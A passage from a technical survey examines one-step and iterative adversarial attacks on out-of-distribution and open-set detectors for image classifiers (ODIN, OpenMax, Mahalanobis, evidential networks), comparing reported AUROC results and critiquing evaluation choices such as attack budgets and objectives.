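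False familiarity attacks lower AUROC more than false novelty attacks here, the reverse of the uninformed test. Because only one group is modified, the two groups' scores can't shift together and keep their ranking, so the ease of raising a logit directly lowers AUROC. The two FGSM results used different budgets, but false familiarity was also stronger in the iterative tests, where both attacks used 0.07.

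The false familiarity row compares one step with many fairly, because both attacks have the same budget. Most of the ranking that remains after one step disappears when the attack can recompute its gradient. In the false novelty row, the budgets differ. The caption to the results gives 0.07 for the iterative attack and 0.04 for FGSM, although Enevoldsen and colleagues write that the iterative attacks used the same or a smaller budget. Some of the drop from 0.34 to 0.06 may therefore come from the larger budget.

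On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.07 is about 18/255, more than twice the 8/255 that many robustness tests use. The AUROC of 0.12 doesn't show how well the detector would perform at the smaller budget. The experiment also covers only one dataset, one network architecture and one familiarity score. Enevoldsen and colleagues say they did not establish whether the results extend to the largest softmax probability. Chen, Li and colleagues attacked that score, but they used ten PGD steps, so their result doesn't show the effect of a single step.

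### ODIN and the use of the same step for detection

The same kind of step can serve a defender if it moves known and unknown images by different amounts. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, built ODIN on this idea. The detector first changes every incoming image to raise its softmax score:

x̃ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ log maxₖ pₖ(x))

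The detector then computes the largest softmax probability of x̃ and compares it with a threshold. This is the uninformed false familiarity attack with the softmax objective, except that the detector performs it and the step is much smaller. In one of the main experiments, ε was 0.0012, compared with 0.07 in the informed attacks on TinyImageNet.

To first order, the step raises the logarithm of the score by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, ε·‖∇ₓ log maxₖ pₖ(x)‖₁. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for known images than for unknown images with the same score. If it is 200 for a known image and 100 for an unknown one, a step of 0.0012 raises their log scores by 0.24 and 0.12, so two images that started with the same score now differ by 0.12 in log score. With a larger ε, the linear approximation breaks down, and they found that detection could get worse.

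ODIN's temperature, usually 1,000, also matters. At a temperature of 1, the softmax score flattens out near its maximum. With ten classes, the score is 0.943 when the top logit leads every other by 5, and 0.9996 when it leads by 10. At a temperature of 1,000, both scores are close to 0.1, but the amount above 0.1 is nearly proportional to the lead, at about 0.00045 for a lead of 5 and 0.0009 for a lead of 10. The score then depends mostly on the average gap between the top logit and the others.

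Liang and colleagues reported large improvements over the plain softmax score, but later results are much less favourable. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated ODIN using the protocol of OpenOOD, a shared benchmark for outlier detectors.

| Study and network | Known images | Unknown images | FPR95, softmax → ODIN | AUROC, softmax → ODIN |
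|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet crops | 34.7% → 4.3% | 95.3% → 99.1% |
| Liang and colleagues, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet crops | 38.9% → 23.4% | 92.9% → 94.2% |
| Liang and colleagues, DenseNet | 80 CIFAR-100 classes | other 20 CIFAR-100 classes | 84.1% → 81.1% | 76.6% → 77.8% |
| Chen, Yeh and colleagues, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 53.1% → 77.0% | 87.2% → 82.2% |
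| Chen, Yeh and colleagues, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | average of six datasets | 37.2% → 63.8% | 89.8% → 86.3% |

ODIN barely helped in the third row, which is the closest to open-set recognition because its known and unknown classes come from the same dataset. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's temperature and step size on 1,000 held-out images from each unknown dataset, which gave it an advantage over the plain softmax score, which has no such settings to tune. They say that the choice of tuning dataset did not appear to matter.

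Dietterich and Guyer didn't find that known images' scores were easier to raise than unknown images' scores, and they object that Liang and colleagues offered no direct evidence of such a difference. The objection is too strong, since the ODIN paper plots gradient sizes for both known and unknown images. But Enevoldsen and colleagues found that ODIN didn't improve on the softmax score in their open-set experiments. ODIN's benefit therefore seems to depend on the network and on how different the unknown images are from the known ones.

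### Whether the reaction to an attack reveals unknown images

Enevoldsen and colleagues also tried using the reaction itself as a score. Their adversarial reaction score is the largest logit after an FGSM step minus the largest logit before it:

r(x) = maxₖ zₖ(x′) − maxₖ zₖ(x)

They tried combinations of their four objectives, both directions and various budgets. The best version, a score-lowering step on the 2-norm with ε = 0.051, had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.83 for the largest logit alone.

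The reaction was also strongly correlated with the original logit. Known and unknown images with the same original largest logit reacted almost identically, so measuring the reaction added little. ODIN relies on known and unknown images reacting differently even when their starting scores are equal, and this experiment didn't find that difference. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Liang and colleagues measured softmax gradients and mostly took their unknown images from other datasets.

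Chen, Yeh and colleagues had more success with score-lowering steps. Their method, PRO, takes several small sign steps to reduce an image's softmax-based score and keeps the lowest value reached. This helps if the scores of unknown images fall more than those of known ones, which they observed after a single step on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. On that network, PRO cut the softmax detector's average FPR95 from 32.9% to 26.4%, although AUROC stayed at 91.6%. With generalised entropy, another softmax-based score, it cut FPR95 from 42.9% to 19.8% and raised AUROC from 92.1% to 95.0%.

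They attribute the difference to training. Adversarial training limits the loss on known images even after the worst permitted change. If this worst-case loss averages below 0.5 and the top class is correct, the average worst-case softmax score is above exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. Training sets no such lower bound on the scores of unknown images.

On TinyImageNet, by contrast, the score-lowering step reduced known images' scores more. Adversarial training can't fully explain this disagreement, because PRO also lowered the softmax detector's FPR95 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, from 37.2% to 31.4%. The choice of score probably matters. With two classes, the softmax probability p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) as the gap between the logits changes. This rate is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.24 when p is 0.6, so a small step hardly changes the score of a known image classified with high confidence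 but can substantially lower the score of an unknown image classified with less confidence. The largest logit doesn't flatten out like this. But PRO did about as well with a temperature-scaled softmax score, so flattening is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The flattening may also explain some of ODIN's poor results. Chen, Yeh and colleagues argue that ODIN's score-raising step barely changes the scores of known images that already score high, but raises the scores of similar-looking unknown images. That argument is most convincing at a temperature of 1, where a known image scoring 0.99 can gain at most 0.01. It is less convincing at ODIN's usual temperature of 1,000, where no score is near its maximum.

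### Newer and larger networks

Recent studies attack larger networks and newer detectors, but their tests differ from Enevoldsen and colleagues'. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) used ten attacks, including FGSM, on four ImageNet networks: ResNet-50, RegNet and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The attacks target the classifier and ignore the detector's score, so they don't test how easily FGSM can raise a logit to hide an unknown object. Still, results from a single VGG32 call for caution, because several otherwise strong detectors performed close to chance on at least one of the four networks, and different detectors failed on different networks.

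*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) reports PGD attacks on a CIFAR-10 network's detector, which draws several noisy samples of each image. Average AUROC was about 79% at a budget of 2/255 and between 54% and 57% at 8/255. Because the attacks are iterative and the detector has its own defence, these results don't show how a single step would affect an undefended logit score. They do show that AUROC can depend heavily on the budget, even well below the 0.07 used on TinyImageNet.

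## One-step attacks on OpenMax and on open-set networks trained against attack

The largest logit is an easy target because an attacker has to raise only one number. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) proposed OpenMax, a rejection component that compares all of an image's logits with the pattern typical of each known class. OpenMax can reject an image with a high leading logit if the other logits don't fit that pattern. This should make a simple attack less effective, but the size of the effect depends on whether the attacker tries to produce a high logit or match the pattern.

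### From logits to an "unknown" class

OpenMax replaces the softmax function in a trained classifier. Bendale and Boult used AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, and called its list of logits the activation vector, v(x). The logits of related classes tend to rise together. For example, a photograph of a great white shark also produces high logits for other sharks and for whales, but very low ones for birds and baseballs.

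Before deployment, the designer runs the training images through the network, keeps those that it classifies correctly, and prepares each class j in three steps:

1. Average the activation vectors of the class's images to get its mean activation vector, μⱼ.
2. Measure the distance from each image's activation vector to μⱼ. Bendale and Boult combined Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which compares only the vectors' directions, but Euclidean distance alone worked about as well.
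3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances. Its cumulative probability Fⱼ(d) estimates how likely it is that an image at distance d is an outlier for the class.

The Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021) state the theory's central result in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*: if the rescaled maximum of many independent draws converges to a limiting distribution, that limit belongs to the Fréchet, Weibull or Gumbel family, whatever distribution the draws came from. The designer therefore needs to model only the largest distances within a class. Bendale and Boult chose to fit the 20 largest distances after experimenting with different numbers. Fitting more distances made OpenMax reject more unknown images, but also more known ones.

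At test time, OpenMax sorts the logits from highest to lowest and moves part of each of the top ten to a new "unknown" class. If vᵢ is the logit ranked i and dᵢ is the image's distance from the mean of that class, then:

wᵢ = 1 − ((10 − i)/10)·Fᵢ(dᵢ)

v̂ᵢ = wᵢ·vᵢ

v̂₀ = Σᵢ (1 − wᵢ)·vᵢ

A softmax over the 1,000 revised logits and v̂₀ gives the final probabilities. Bendale and Boult's printed algorithm has 1 − Fᵢ where Fᵢ should be, which would penalise images close to the mean. Their text describes the version above.

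Suppose a ten-class network gives an image logits of 10, 6 and eight zeros. If the outlier probabilities are 0.8 for the top class and 0.5 for the second, OpenMax multiplies their logits by 0.28 and 0.6, which reduces them to 2.8 and 3.6. It adds the removed amounts, 7.2 and 2.4, to get an "unknown" logit of 9.6, which gives "unknown" a probability above 0.99. If the top class's outlier probability were only 0.1, its logit would fall only to 9.1, the "unknown" logit would be 3.3, and OpenMax would accept the image.

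OpenMax rejects an image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below an uncertainty threshold. Bendale and Boult kept this threshold for unknown objects that closely resemble a known class, such as an unfamiliar species of shark. The logits of such an image can follow the known class's pattern with lower values, so their distance from the class mean may not be enough to reject it.

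They also proved that OpenMax accepts inputs only within a limited region, whereas softmax can give high confidence arbitrarily far from the training data. But the proof does not rule out adversarial images, because it concerns distances between activation vectors. Changing each pixel by a few brightness levels can move an activation vector a long way, including into an accepted region.

### The adversarial images that Bendale and Boult left out

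Bendale and Boult still expected OpenMax to refuse many adversarial images, because an attacker has to produce a high logit for the target class and also keep the logits of the other 999 classes plausible relative to it. In their example, an attack altered a photograph of a hammerhead shark so that AlexNet classified it as a scuba diver. OpenMax refused the image because its logits didn't fit the scuba diver pattern. After a slight blur, OpenMax accepted it as a hammerhead with a probability of 0.79.

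They did not expect this to work for similar classes. If the attack had turned the hammerhead into a great white shark, the two patterns would have been so alike that OpenMax would probably have accepted the image.

This is why they left adversarial images out of their experiments. If they had picked pairs of classes at random, most pairs would have been very different and OpenMax would have rejected most of the images. If they had picked the most similar class each time, OpenMax would have accepted the images. They knew of no meaningful way to choose between these options, so any rejection rate would have mainly reflected how they chose the pairs.

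The experiments instead used 50,000 known images, 15,000 images from 360 unknown classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which people cannot recognise but which networks assign to a class with near certainty. OpenMax classified 3,450 more images (4.3% of the total) correctly than softmax with its best threshold. The fooling images are weak evidence about attacks on OpenMax, because their makers optimised them to get a high score from an ordinary classifier without constraining the remaining logits to be realistic.

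Bendale and Boult were right that the result depends on which adversarial images the tester generates. Those images depend on the attack's objective as well as its target class. An attacker who knows how OpenMax works can change the objective to push an image's activations directly toward a class's mean activation vector.

### Aiming at class outputs or at mean activation vectors

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, carried out that attack. Their method, LOTS (logits optimized targeting system), takes a target vector t and repeatedly changes the image to reduce

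½‖t − v(x)‖²

Each step follows the gradient, scaled so that the pixel with the largest gradient entry changes by one brightness level. The other pixels change by less, unlike in a sign step, which changes them all by the same amount. The attack stops as soon as the network assigns the target class, and counts as a failure if this hasn't happened after 500 steps.

Two kinds of target were compared. A class-output target has a logit of 100 for the chosen class and −100 for every other class, which resembles the aim of an ordinary targeted attack. The other kind is the chosen class's mean activation vector, which OpenMax uses.

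Rozsa and colleagues tested GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, with softmax and with OpenMax. They attacked twelve images: eight photographs that both versions classified correctly, two patterned fooling images and two images of random noise. OpenMax rejected the last four before any attack. For each image, they tried to reach every other known class, a total of 999 or 1,000 targets. The table gives the range and average of the success rates over the twelve images.

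| Rejection component | Target | Classes reached, range | Classes reached, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (softmax) | Class outputs | 99.0–100% | 99.8% |
| None (softmax) | Mean activation vector | 95.0–100% | 98.3% |
| OpenMax | Class outputs | 64.5–91.0% | 79.9% |
| OpenMax | Mean activation vector | 94.7–100% | 98.3% |

OpenMax blocks about a fifth of the attacks that target class outputs, but almost none of those that target mean activation vectors. The success rate rose most for a photograph of a marmot, from 64.5% to 99.5%. OpenMax also accepted the two noise images, which it had previously rejected, as members of about 95% of the known classes.

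An example with three logits shows why the choice of target vector matters. If the target class has a mean activation vector of (12, 6, 0), an attack aimed at (100, −100, −100) might bring an image to (20, −5, −8), and an attack aimed at the mean might bring it to (10, 5, 1). The first image's top logit is twice as high, but its Euclidean distance from the mean is 15.8, compared with 2.4 for the second. Softmax therefore gives the first image higher confidence, but OpenMax is far more likely to reject it.

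Both attacks had the same limit of 500 steps, so the number of steps doesn't explain the gap between 79.9% and 98.3%. As in Megyeri's PGD tests, the mismatched objective makes the network look more robust than it is. Class-output targets worked slightly better against softmax, so a tester who chose an objective from the softmax results would have picked the weaker one for OpenMax.

In principle, 500 steps of one brightness level can take a pixel across its whole range, so the attack had no effective limit on how much it could change an image. Rozsa and colleagues measured how similar each altered image was to the original, on a perceptual scale where 1 means identical. For the eight photographs under OpenMax, attacks on the mean activation vectors averaged 0.991 or higher, so the successful changes were usually very hard to see.

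The results probably overstate how easily LOTS defeats the complete OpenMax method, which includes an uncertainty threshold, at this level of visibility. Rozsa and colleagues did not apply the threshold and took the class with the highest probability as OpenMax's answer. The attack stopped as soon as that answer changed, so the final confidence could be low. One stingray photograph went from 92.2% confidence in the correct class to 28.9% confidence in "goldfish". With a threshold of 0.3, OpenMax would have rejected that image, although the attacker could have raised the confidence with more steps.

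Rozsa and colleagues concluded that softmax and OpenMax are equally vulnerable when the attack aims at the classes' mean activation vectors, partly because a statistical test found no significant difference in image quality (p = 0.741). Twelve images are too few to establish equality, but the success rates are so close that any difference is likely to be small. They also conjectured, but didn't test, that an attacker without the exact means could do about as well by averaging the activation vectors of several correctly classified images.

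A one-step version of the attack would be

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓ‖μ_c − v(x)‖²)

where c is the known class that the attacker wants OpenMax to accept. Rozsa and colleagues did not test this step. It has to bring many logits close to particular values at once, using a gradient computed only at the original image, so it is probably less effective than a single step that raises the largest logit.

Rozsa and colleagues ruled out differentiating OpenMax's own probabilities because their OpenMax ran outside the network, where standard attack tools couldn't reach it. A tester could rewrite it as part of the network, but the gradient might still be a poor guide. Far from a class's mean, the Weibull probability is almost flat at 1, whereas the squared distance keeps growing. The probability therefore contributes little to the gradient, and the step may not move the image towards the mean.

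### Training an OpenMax network on attacked images

In *Open-set Adversarial Defense*, Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020) tested OpenMax with FGSM and then tried to build a network that could withstand the attack. They split the ten CIFAR-10 classes at random into six known and four unknown classes, and repeated this three times. In one split, the network learned to recognize airplanes, automobiles, birds, deer, dogs and trucks, and had to reject cats, frogs, horses and ships. They did the same with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and used 20 known and 180 unknown classes from TinyImageNet.

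The undefended system was a ResNet-18 with OpenMax. On CIFAR-10, FGSM with ε = 0.3 reduced its AUROC from 81.2% to 51.5%, about the level of chance, and its accuracy on known images from 93.1% to 31.9%.

The defence starts with adversarial training, in which the network learns to classify images that an attack has just altered. It adds three parts:

- Denoising layers inside the network replace each internal feature with a weighted average of similar features elsewhere in the image, which should cancel out some of the attack's effect.
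- A decoder tries to reconstruct the original image from the features of the attacked one. To make this possible, the features have to retain more information than the class boundaries require, and some of it may help to identify unknown images.
- A second classifier predicts whether the image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which encourages the network to learn the structure of objects.

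The training loss is the sum of the classification, reconstruction and rotation losses. OpenMax is applied only after training, so training does not directly make the "unknown" probability robust to attack.

*Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (Shao, Perera and colleagues, 2022) presents a later version of the defense, with changed denoising layers and a second network that receives only unmodified images. During training, each network learns to match the other's class probabilities. A single network given both unmodified and attacked images had an AUROC of 62.9% under FGSM on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.1% for the pair.

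The table gives the average AUROC over the three splits. PGD took five steps.

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, FGSM | Undefended, PGD | 2020 defence, FGSM | 2020 defence, PGD | 2022 defence, FGSM | 2022 defence, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 91.3% | 56.4% | 54.1% | 71.4% | 71.6% | 79.4% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 51.5% | 45.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 74.4% |
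| TinyImageNet | 59.5% | 48.0% | 48.6% | 70.8% | 58.3% | 76.8% | 59.9% |

Both defences clearly improve on the undefended network, but the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet results look much better under FGSM than under PGD. On TinyImageNet, the 2022 defence has an AUROC of 76.8% under FGSM and only 59.9% under PGD, about ten points above chance.

Most of the 2020 defence's benefit seems to come from adversarial training. In a separate comparison under PGD on CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone raised AUROC from 45.9% to 66.1%, and adding the defence's three other parts raised it to 69.6%. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, an existing method with denoising layers reached 69.8% under PGD. That was less than a point below the 2020 defence, a smaller difference than the variation of about two points between splits.

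Shao and colleagues ran another PGD test with a fixed threshold, using all ten CIFAR-10 classes as known and taking unknown images from ImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. They measured the macro-averaged F1 score, which gives every class equal weight and penalises both wrong labels and wrong refusals. PGD reduced the undefended network's score from 76–82% to 4–7%, depending on the unknown dataset. The 2020 defence scored 44–47%, and the 2022 defence 58–67%. Because the measure also counts confusion between known classes, these figures don't show how much of the drop came from OpenMax accepting unknown images.

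### The size of the steps

Shao and colleagues don't state their pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.3 is nearly ten times the common budget of 8/255. If they run from −1 to 1, it is still about 38 of 255 brightness levels.

The PGD attack was much smaller than the FGSM attack. The 2020 paper gives only the number of steps, five, but Shao and colleagues later gave the step size as 0.01. The attack could therefore change a pixel by at most 0.05, a sixth of the FGSM step, unless it started from a random point.

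PGD did more damage to the undefended CIFAR-10 network, even though its range was smaller. Accuracy was 31.9% after FGSM's single step of 0.3 and 13.0% after PGD's five small steps. This suggests that the FGSM step was too long for the gradient at the original image to remain a good guide. A shorter single step might have done more damage, so a tester should try several values of ε instead of assuming that the largest is the strictest.

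The comparison is harder to interpret for the defended networks. Shao and colleagues describe training on images from either FGSM or PGD, so the two columns probably come from separately trained networks. The drop from 79.1% to 70.7% on CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect the training as well as the attack. PGD with the full range of 0.3 would presumably reduce performance further, but the comparison doesn't include it.

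### The same attack on known and unknown images

Shao and colleagues attacked known images by raising the loss for the true label, and unknown images by raising the loss for the predicted class. When the network classifies a known image correctly, the true label is the predicted class, so the two rules are identical. The undefended network classified 93% of the known CIFAR-10 images correctly. The attack is therefore almost entirely uninformed, in Enevoldsen and colleagues' sense, even though the tester knew which images were unknown.

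Raising the loss for the predicted class makes an unknown image look less familiar to a softmax detector, and can do the same under OpenMax. Suppose a network is given an image of a cat, an unknown class, and assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "dog", 0.3 to "deer" and 0.2 to "truck". The gradient of the "dog" loss with respect to the three logits is −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A small gradient sign step on the image therefore mainly lowers the "dog" logit and divides the upward push between the other two. This can move the image further from the dog pattern without bringing it close to any other, which makes OpenMax more likely to reject it. A large step may bring the image close to the pattern of another known class, although the attack doesn't optimize for that.

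The AUROC of 51.5% is consistent with an attack that mixes the scores of the two groups without reversing their order. Enevoldsen and colleagues, however, reduced the AUROC of a largest-logit detector to 0.12, well below chance, with a single informed step on unknown images. They used a different network and different data, and OpenMax may be harder to fool in one step. But an attack that moved unknown images towards a class mean would be a harder test for all the networks in the table. The defended network's 79.1% is best read as its performance against a large classifier-loss step, and it could do much worse against an attacker who wants unknown images accepted.

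### Signs that FGSM was too easy for the defended networks

Some results under FGSM are better than the undefended network's results on unmodified images. On TinyImageNet, the undefended network correctly classified 56.8% of unmodified images from known classes. Under FGSM, the adversarially trained network correctly classified 66.6% and the 2022 defence 81.2%.

Shao and colleagues attributed this to overfitting. With only 20 known classes and 500 training images in each, a large network can memorise the training set, and adversarial training gives it more varied images. This is plausible, but the same result appeared in the 2022 paper's larger ImageNet experiment, which had 100 known classes. The adversarially trained network was again more accurate under FGSM (70.2%) than the undefended network was without an attack (64.8%). ImageNet has roughly 1,000 to 1,300 training images per class,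 so a shortage of data is a less convincing explanation there.

Label leaking may also have contributed. A one-step attack that uses the true label leaves a pattern in the image that depends on that label. A network trained on such images can learn to infer the label from the pattern, which makes attacked images easier to classify. Shao and colleagues used the same FGSM settings and true labels in training and testing, so label leaking was possible. Results for the defended networks on unmodified images would help to separate the two explanations, because overfitting predicts high accuracy there too. The papers' main tables report results on unmodified images only for the undefended network, so the CIFAR-10 figures of 81.2% and 79.1% do not mean that FGSM lowered the defended network's AUROC by only two points.

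Attacks transferred from another network are further evidence that direct FGSM was too weak. In the 2022 paper, Shao and colleagues computed FGSM images on a separately trained VGG-13 and tested the defended CIFAR-10 networks on them.

| CIFAR-10 network | Attack | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, transferred | AUROC, direct | AUROC, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 defence | FGSM | 88.2% | 82.2% | 79.1% | 73.6% |
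| 2022 defence | FGSM | 93.4% | 83.0% | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| 2022 defence | PGD | 76.3% | 84.9% | 74.4% | 76.8% |

FGSM does more damage to both defences when transferred, whereas PGD does less, as is normal for a transferred attack. This is probably either because the defended networks' gradients at the original image poorly predict the effect of a step of 0.3, which is a form of gradient masking, or because direct FGSM images carry label information that transferred ones lack. The runs were not identical, since the undefended network's AUROC without an attack was 80.0% in the transfer experiments and 81.2% in the direct ones, but this difference is too small to explain the FGSM result. On SVHN, transferred FGSM also reduced the 2022 defence's accuracy to 85.9%, compared with 90.7% under direct FGSM, although AUROC was slightly higher under the transferred attack.

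## Whether detectors flag FGSM images as outliers

Testers also treat FGSM images themselves as the outliers. They attack known images using the classifier's loss and check whether the detector flags the results. AUROC is then the probability that an unmodified known image scores as more familiar than an attacked one. A value below 0.5 means the attack makes images look more familiar. Testers who use this method assume that the detector should flag attacked images, which Chen, Li and colleagues dispute.

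### The Mahalanobis detector

Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a single detector for unknown and adversarial images. It uses the features inside the classifier instead of the logits. The designer prepares it in three steps:

1. Run the training images through the classifier and record each one's feature vector, h(x), at a chosen layer.
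2. Average the feature vectors of each class c to get the class mean, μ_c.
3. Subtract from every feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix, Σ, from all these differences. The matrix records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together.

The familiarity score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

s(x) = −min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

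The factor Σ⁻¹ scales each difference relative to the normal variation. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within a class. An image that differs from the class mean by 3 in only the first feature has a squared distance of (3/2)² = 2.25. If it differs by 3 in only the second feature, the squared distance is (3/0.5)² = 36. The two images are equally unusual by Euclidean distance, which OpenMax can use on the logits.

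All classes share one covariance matrix, Σ, partly because estimating a separate matrix for each class would take too much data. The last feature layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 features, so Σ has 131,328 distinct entries. On CIFAR-10, a shared matrix can be estimated from all 50,000 training images, but a separate matrix would have only the 5,000 from its class. Lee and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason. If the features of every class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities take the form of a softmax classifier, so a network trained with softmax may have learned features that roughly fit this model.

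### Layer weights fitted on FGSM images

An attack may leave a clearer trace in an early layer than in the last one. Lee and colleagues therefore computed the score at several layers and added the results with a weight for each layer:

s(x) = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ·s_ℓ(x)

The detector's weights were chosen by logistic regression to find the combination that best separates unmodified images from attacked ones. This requires examples of attacked images, but a defender rarely knows which attack to expect. In one experiment, the weights were fitted on FGSM images alone, and the detector was then tested on three other attacks: an early iterative version of FGSM, DeepFool, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that causes a mistake. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was above 99% for the FGSM images. The detector also worked well on the iterative version, but less well on DeepFool.

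FGSM images are probably easy for a detector to learn from. A single sign step changes almost every pixel by exactly ε, and a detector can learn to recognise this noise of uniform strength. DeepFool often makes much smaller changes, so weights tuned to FGSM noise may be of little use for detecting its images. Fitting and testing a detector on FGSM images with the same ε therefore mostly shows whether it can recognise that one kind of noise. Testing at several smaller values of ε, and with at least one attack not used for fitting, would be more informative. None of these tests covers an attacker who also tries to keep the distance measured by the detector small. Testing that requires an attack aimed at the detector.

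### Watching entropy as the budget grows

Some classifiers estimate their own uncertainty, and FGSM can test whether that estimate rises when the classifier starts making mistakes. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, trained a network to output an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each of K classes instead of a softmax probability. The class probabilities and the overall uncertainty u are then:

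pₖ = (eₖ + 1)/S, u = K/S, where S = Σⱼ (eⱼ + 1)

With ten classes and no evidence, S is 10, every class has a probability of 0.1, and u is 1. If the network outputs 90 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, S is 100, that class has a probability of 0.91, and u falls to 0.1. Softmax probabilities cannot show the total amount of evidence, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

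Sensoy and colleagues attacked several networks with FGSM at increasing values of ε and plotted each network's accuracy and the entropy of its predictions as a share of the maximum. In the ten-class example, this share falls from 100% with no evidence to about 22% with 90 units of evidence for one class. On MNIST, a network that used dropout to estimate uncertainty kept the highest accuracy under attack but stayed confident when it was wrong. The evidential network's entropy rose as its accuracy fell. Sensoy and colleagues excluded deep ensembles because their training already included adversarial images.

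The range of ε to look for in such a plot is where accuracy has dropped but entropy is still low, because a rejection threshold would accept those mistakes. At very large ε the noise is obvious, so high entropy there shows little more than that the network can detect noise. Average entropy can also hide confident mistakes. If half the attacked images have 90% of the maximum entropy and half have 10%, the average is 50%, even though the classifier is very confident about half of them.

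A single step is also unlikely to make the network confident in a wrong answer. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues tested evidential networks and related models against stronger attacks in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). All the models output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible class probabilities on which Sensoy and colleagues' formulas are also based. Some attacks targeted the predicted label, and others targeted the uncertainty estimate to make known images look uncertain or unknown images look certain. They concluded that the estimates did not reliably identify wrong predictions, adversarial images or unknown images under attack. Adversarial training helped only a little, while taking the median output over several noisy copies of an image helped considerably more.

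The entropy test on FGSM images was therefore too favourable to evidential networks. It showed that they can be less overconfident than dropout networks under one attack, but not that their uncertainty rises whenever an attack succeeds.

### Sixteen detectors and four attacks

Lorenz and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind described here. They took sixteen post-hoc detectors, which a designer can add to a trained classifier without retraining it, and extended the OpenOOD benchmark to include attacked images. The classifiers were a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, and a ResNet-50 and a Swin-T transformer for the full ImageNet with 1,000 classes. All four attacks targeted the classifier:

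- FGSM, with a budget of 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.
- PGD, with the same budgets.
- DeepFool, which treats the boundaries between classes as flat and looks for the shortest Euclidean path across the nearest one.
- Masked PGD, which changes only one randomly placed square, of 8 × 8 pixels on CIFAR and 60 × 60 on ImageNet. It has no limit per pixel, so the change is visible.

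The table gives AUROC in percent for FGSM and PGD.

| Detector | Basis of the score | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, FGSM | CIFAR-100, PGD | ImageNet ResNet-50, FGSM | ImageNet ResNet-50, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Largest softmax probability | 81.1 | 43.6 | 85.1 | 27.0 | 70.5 | 4.1 |
| MLS | Largest logit | 81.0 | 39.7 | 87.6 | 24.4 | 74.2 | 0.1 |
| EBO | Energy | 81.0 | 39.6 | 88.1 | 24.5 | 74.4 | 0.1 |
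| ODIN | Softmax after a small step, with temperature | 83.2 | 33.3 | 90.2 | 17.6 | 72.6 | 0.9 |
| GEN | Generalised entropy of the softmax output | 81.3 | 41.8 | 87.1 | 26.0 | 73.3 | 0.2 |
| KLM | Match to each class's typical softmax output | 66.0 | 60.9 | 80.8 | 45.8 | 71.6 | 40.8 |
| ReAct | Energy after capping large activations | 79.8 | 45.2 | 88.3 | 25.1 | 74.1 | 4.2 |
| DICE | Energy after removing less important weights | 72.7 | 36.1 | 86.5 | 23.5 | 71.2 | 0.1 |
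| ASH | Energy after pruning activations | 70.6 | 31.2 | 88.1 | 24.5 | 70.0 | 0.2 |
| SCALE | Energy after rescaling activations | 77.5 | 34.5 | 85.6 | 16.2 | 66.3 | 0.2 |
| NNGuide | Energy weighted by similarity to training images | 53.0 | 30.3 | 77.6 | 17.1 | 73.5 | 0.1 |
| ViM | Logits plus unusual feature directions | 84.4 | 56.8 | 74.8 | 42.8 | 71.3 | 5.2 |
| KNN | Distance to nearby training images | 82.1 | 69.2 | 84.7 | 43.1 | 68.4 | 55.7 |
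| Gram | Correlations between features | 56.5 | 22.5 | 79.2 | 17.1 | 59.7 | 0.1 |
| MDS | Mahalanobis distance | 79.2 | 84.5 | 51.3 | 84.2 | 52.9 | 99.95 |
| RMDS | Relative Mahalanobis distance | 80.7 | 82.7 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 73.3 | 95.2 |

Fourteen of the sixteen detectors do better on FGSM images than on PGD images in all three settings. The plain Mahalanobis detector does worse on FGSM images in all three, and the relative Mahalanobis detector's results vary by setting. A designer who chose a detector for CIFAR-100 from the FGSM results would pick ODIN (90.2%) and reject the plain Mahalanobis detector (51.3%). Under PGD, the plain Mahalanobis detector is the best of the sixteen (84.2%) and ODIN is one of the worst (17.6%).

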